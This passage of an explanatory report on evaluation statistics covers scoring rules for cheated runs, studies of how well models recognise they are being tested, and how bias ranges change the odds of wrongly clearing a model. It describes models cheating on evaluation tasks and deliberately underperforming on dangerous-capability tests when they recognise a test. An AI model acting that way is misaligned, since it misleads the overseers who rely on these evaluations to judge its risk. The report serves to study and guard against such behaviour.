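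Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The other two rules are more useful as limits on the score. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest plausible score and counting it as success gives the highest, since a model that cheated might or might not have solved the task honestly, provided the evaluator has found all the cheating.

Suppose that on the 50-task evaluation the model succeeds honestly on 27 tasks, cheats on 5 and fails the other 18. Its score is 27 out of 50 (0.54) if cheating counts as failure, 27 out of 45 (0.60) if we discard those runs, and 32 out of 50 (0.64) if cheating counts as success. The first score clears the model, the second is exactly at the threshold and the third flags it.

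### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in real use. It could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation and be wrongly cleared. It could also use its knowledge of the test to cheat and score higher.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They asked each model a few questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as whether the conversation seemed intended for a practical purpose or for assessment. They summarised the answers with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

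Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest among their company's models.

These measurements can be biased too. Different questions work best for different models, and using one fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which company's model wrote the real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

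Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't give the size of the bias. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tasks as tests, and its success rate on those tasks falls by *d*, its score falls short by *r* × *d*. A model that recognises 80% of tasks and does 12.5 percentage points worse on them has a shortfall of ten points, while one that recognises every task but doesn't change its behaviour has none. Li and colleagues measured something close to *r*, but the developer also needs *d*.

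There is less evidence on *d*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A high AUROC is therefore a reason to look for a change in behaviour, but it isn't evidence of one.

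Evaluators could estimate the shortfall by giving the model the same capability test twice, once as normal and once with its recognition of the test suppressed, and comparing the scores. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have, and the adjustment could itself make the model better or worse at the tasks.

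### Adding bias as a range

Calculating random error to two decimal places is useful even if the bias could be ten points. If the calculation's assumptions hold, random error sets a lower limit on the score's uncertainty, because bias adds to the average squared error and never cancels the random part. If an evaluation has a 19% chance of missing a model because of luck alone, a developer can reject the evaluation as too short without settling any argument about bias.

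That lower limit applies to the score as a measurement, not to each kind of wrong decision. An evaluation that overstates capability produces fewer wrong clearances and more wrong flags. The developer can show both effects by stating a range for the bias and repeating the calculation across it. For example, if it believes the 50-task evaluation could overstate a model's success rate by up to five points or understate it by up to ten, it would repeat the calculation across that range.

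| | Overstates by 5 points | No bias | Understates by 5 points | Understates by 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong clearance, true capability 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Wrong clearance, true capability 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Wrong flag, true capability 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a clearance is wrong, given 27 successes | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

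The first and last rows match only by coincidence. The last row treats every average test score as equally likely beforehand.

If the developer thought shortfalls of zero, five and ten points were equally likely, the chance that the clearance was wrong would average 0.45 instead of 0.19. The full range is more informative because readers may disagree about how likely each shortfall is.

With a longer test, the chance that the clearance was wrong depends even more on the bias. If the model succeeded on 270 of 500 tasks, the same proportion as 27 of 50, that chance would be below 0.01 with no bias and 0.96 with a ten-point shortfall. At that point, the developer should spend its time checking tasks and trying other set-ups rather than writing more tasks.

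The decision rule can also take the range into account. The cautious rule from earlier, which makes no allowance for bias, flags a model at 24 successes. Allowing for a five-point shortfall lowers this threshold to 22, and allowing for ten points lowers it to 19. If the evaluation in fact has no bias, a model with a true capability of 0.40 would be wrongly flagged in 16% of cases with a threshold of 24, 33% with 22 and 66% with 19. An audit that narrowed the possible shortfall from ten points to five would therefore halve the wrong flags for that model.
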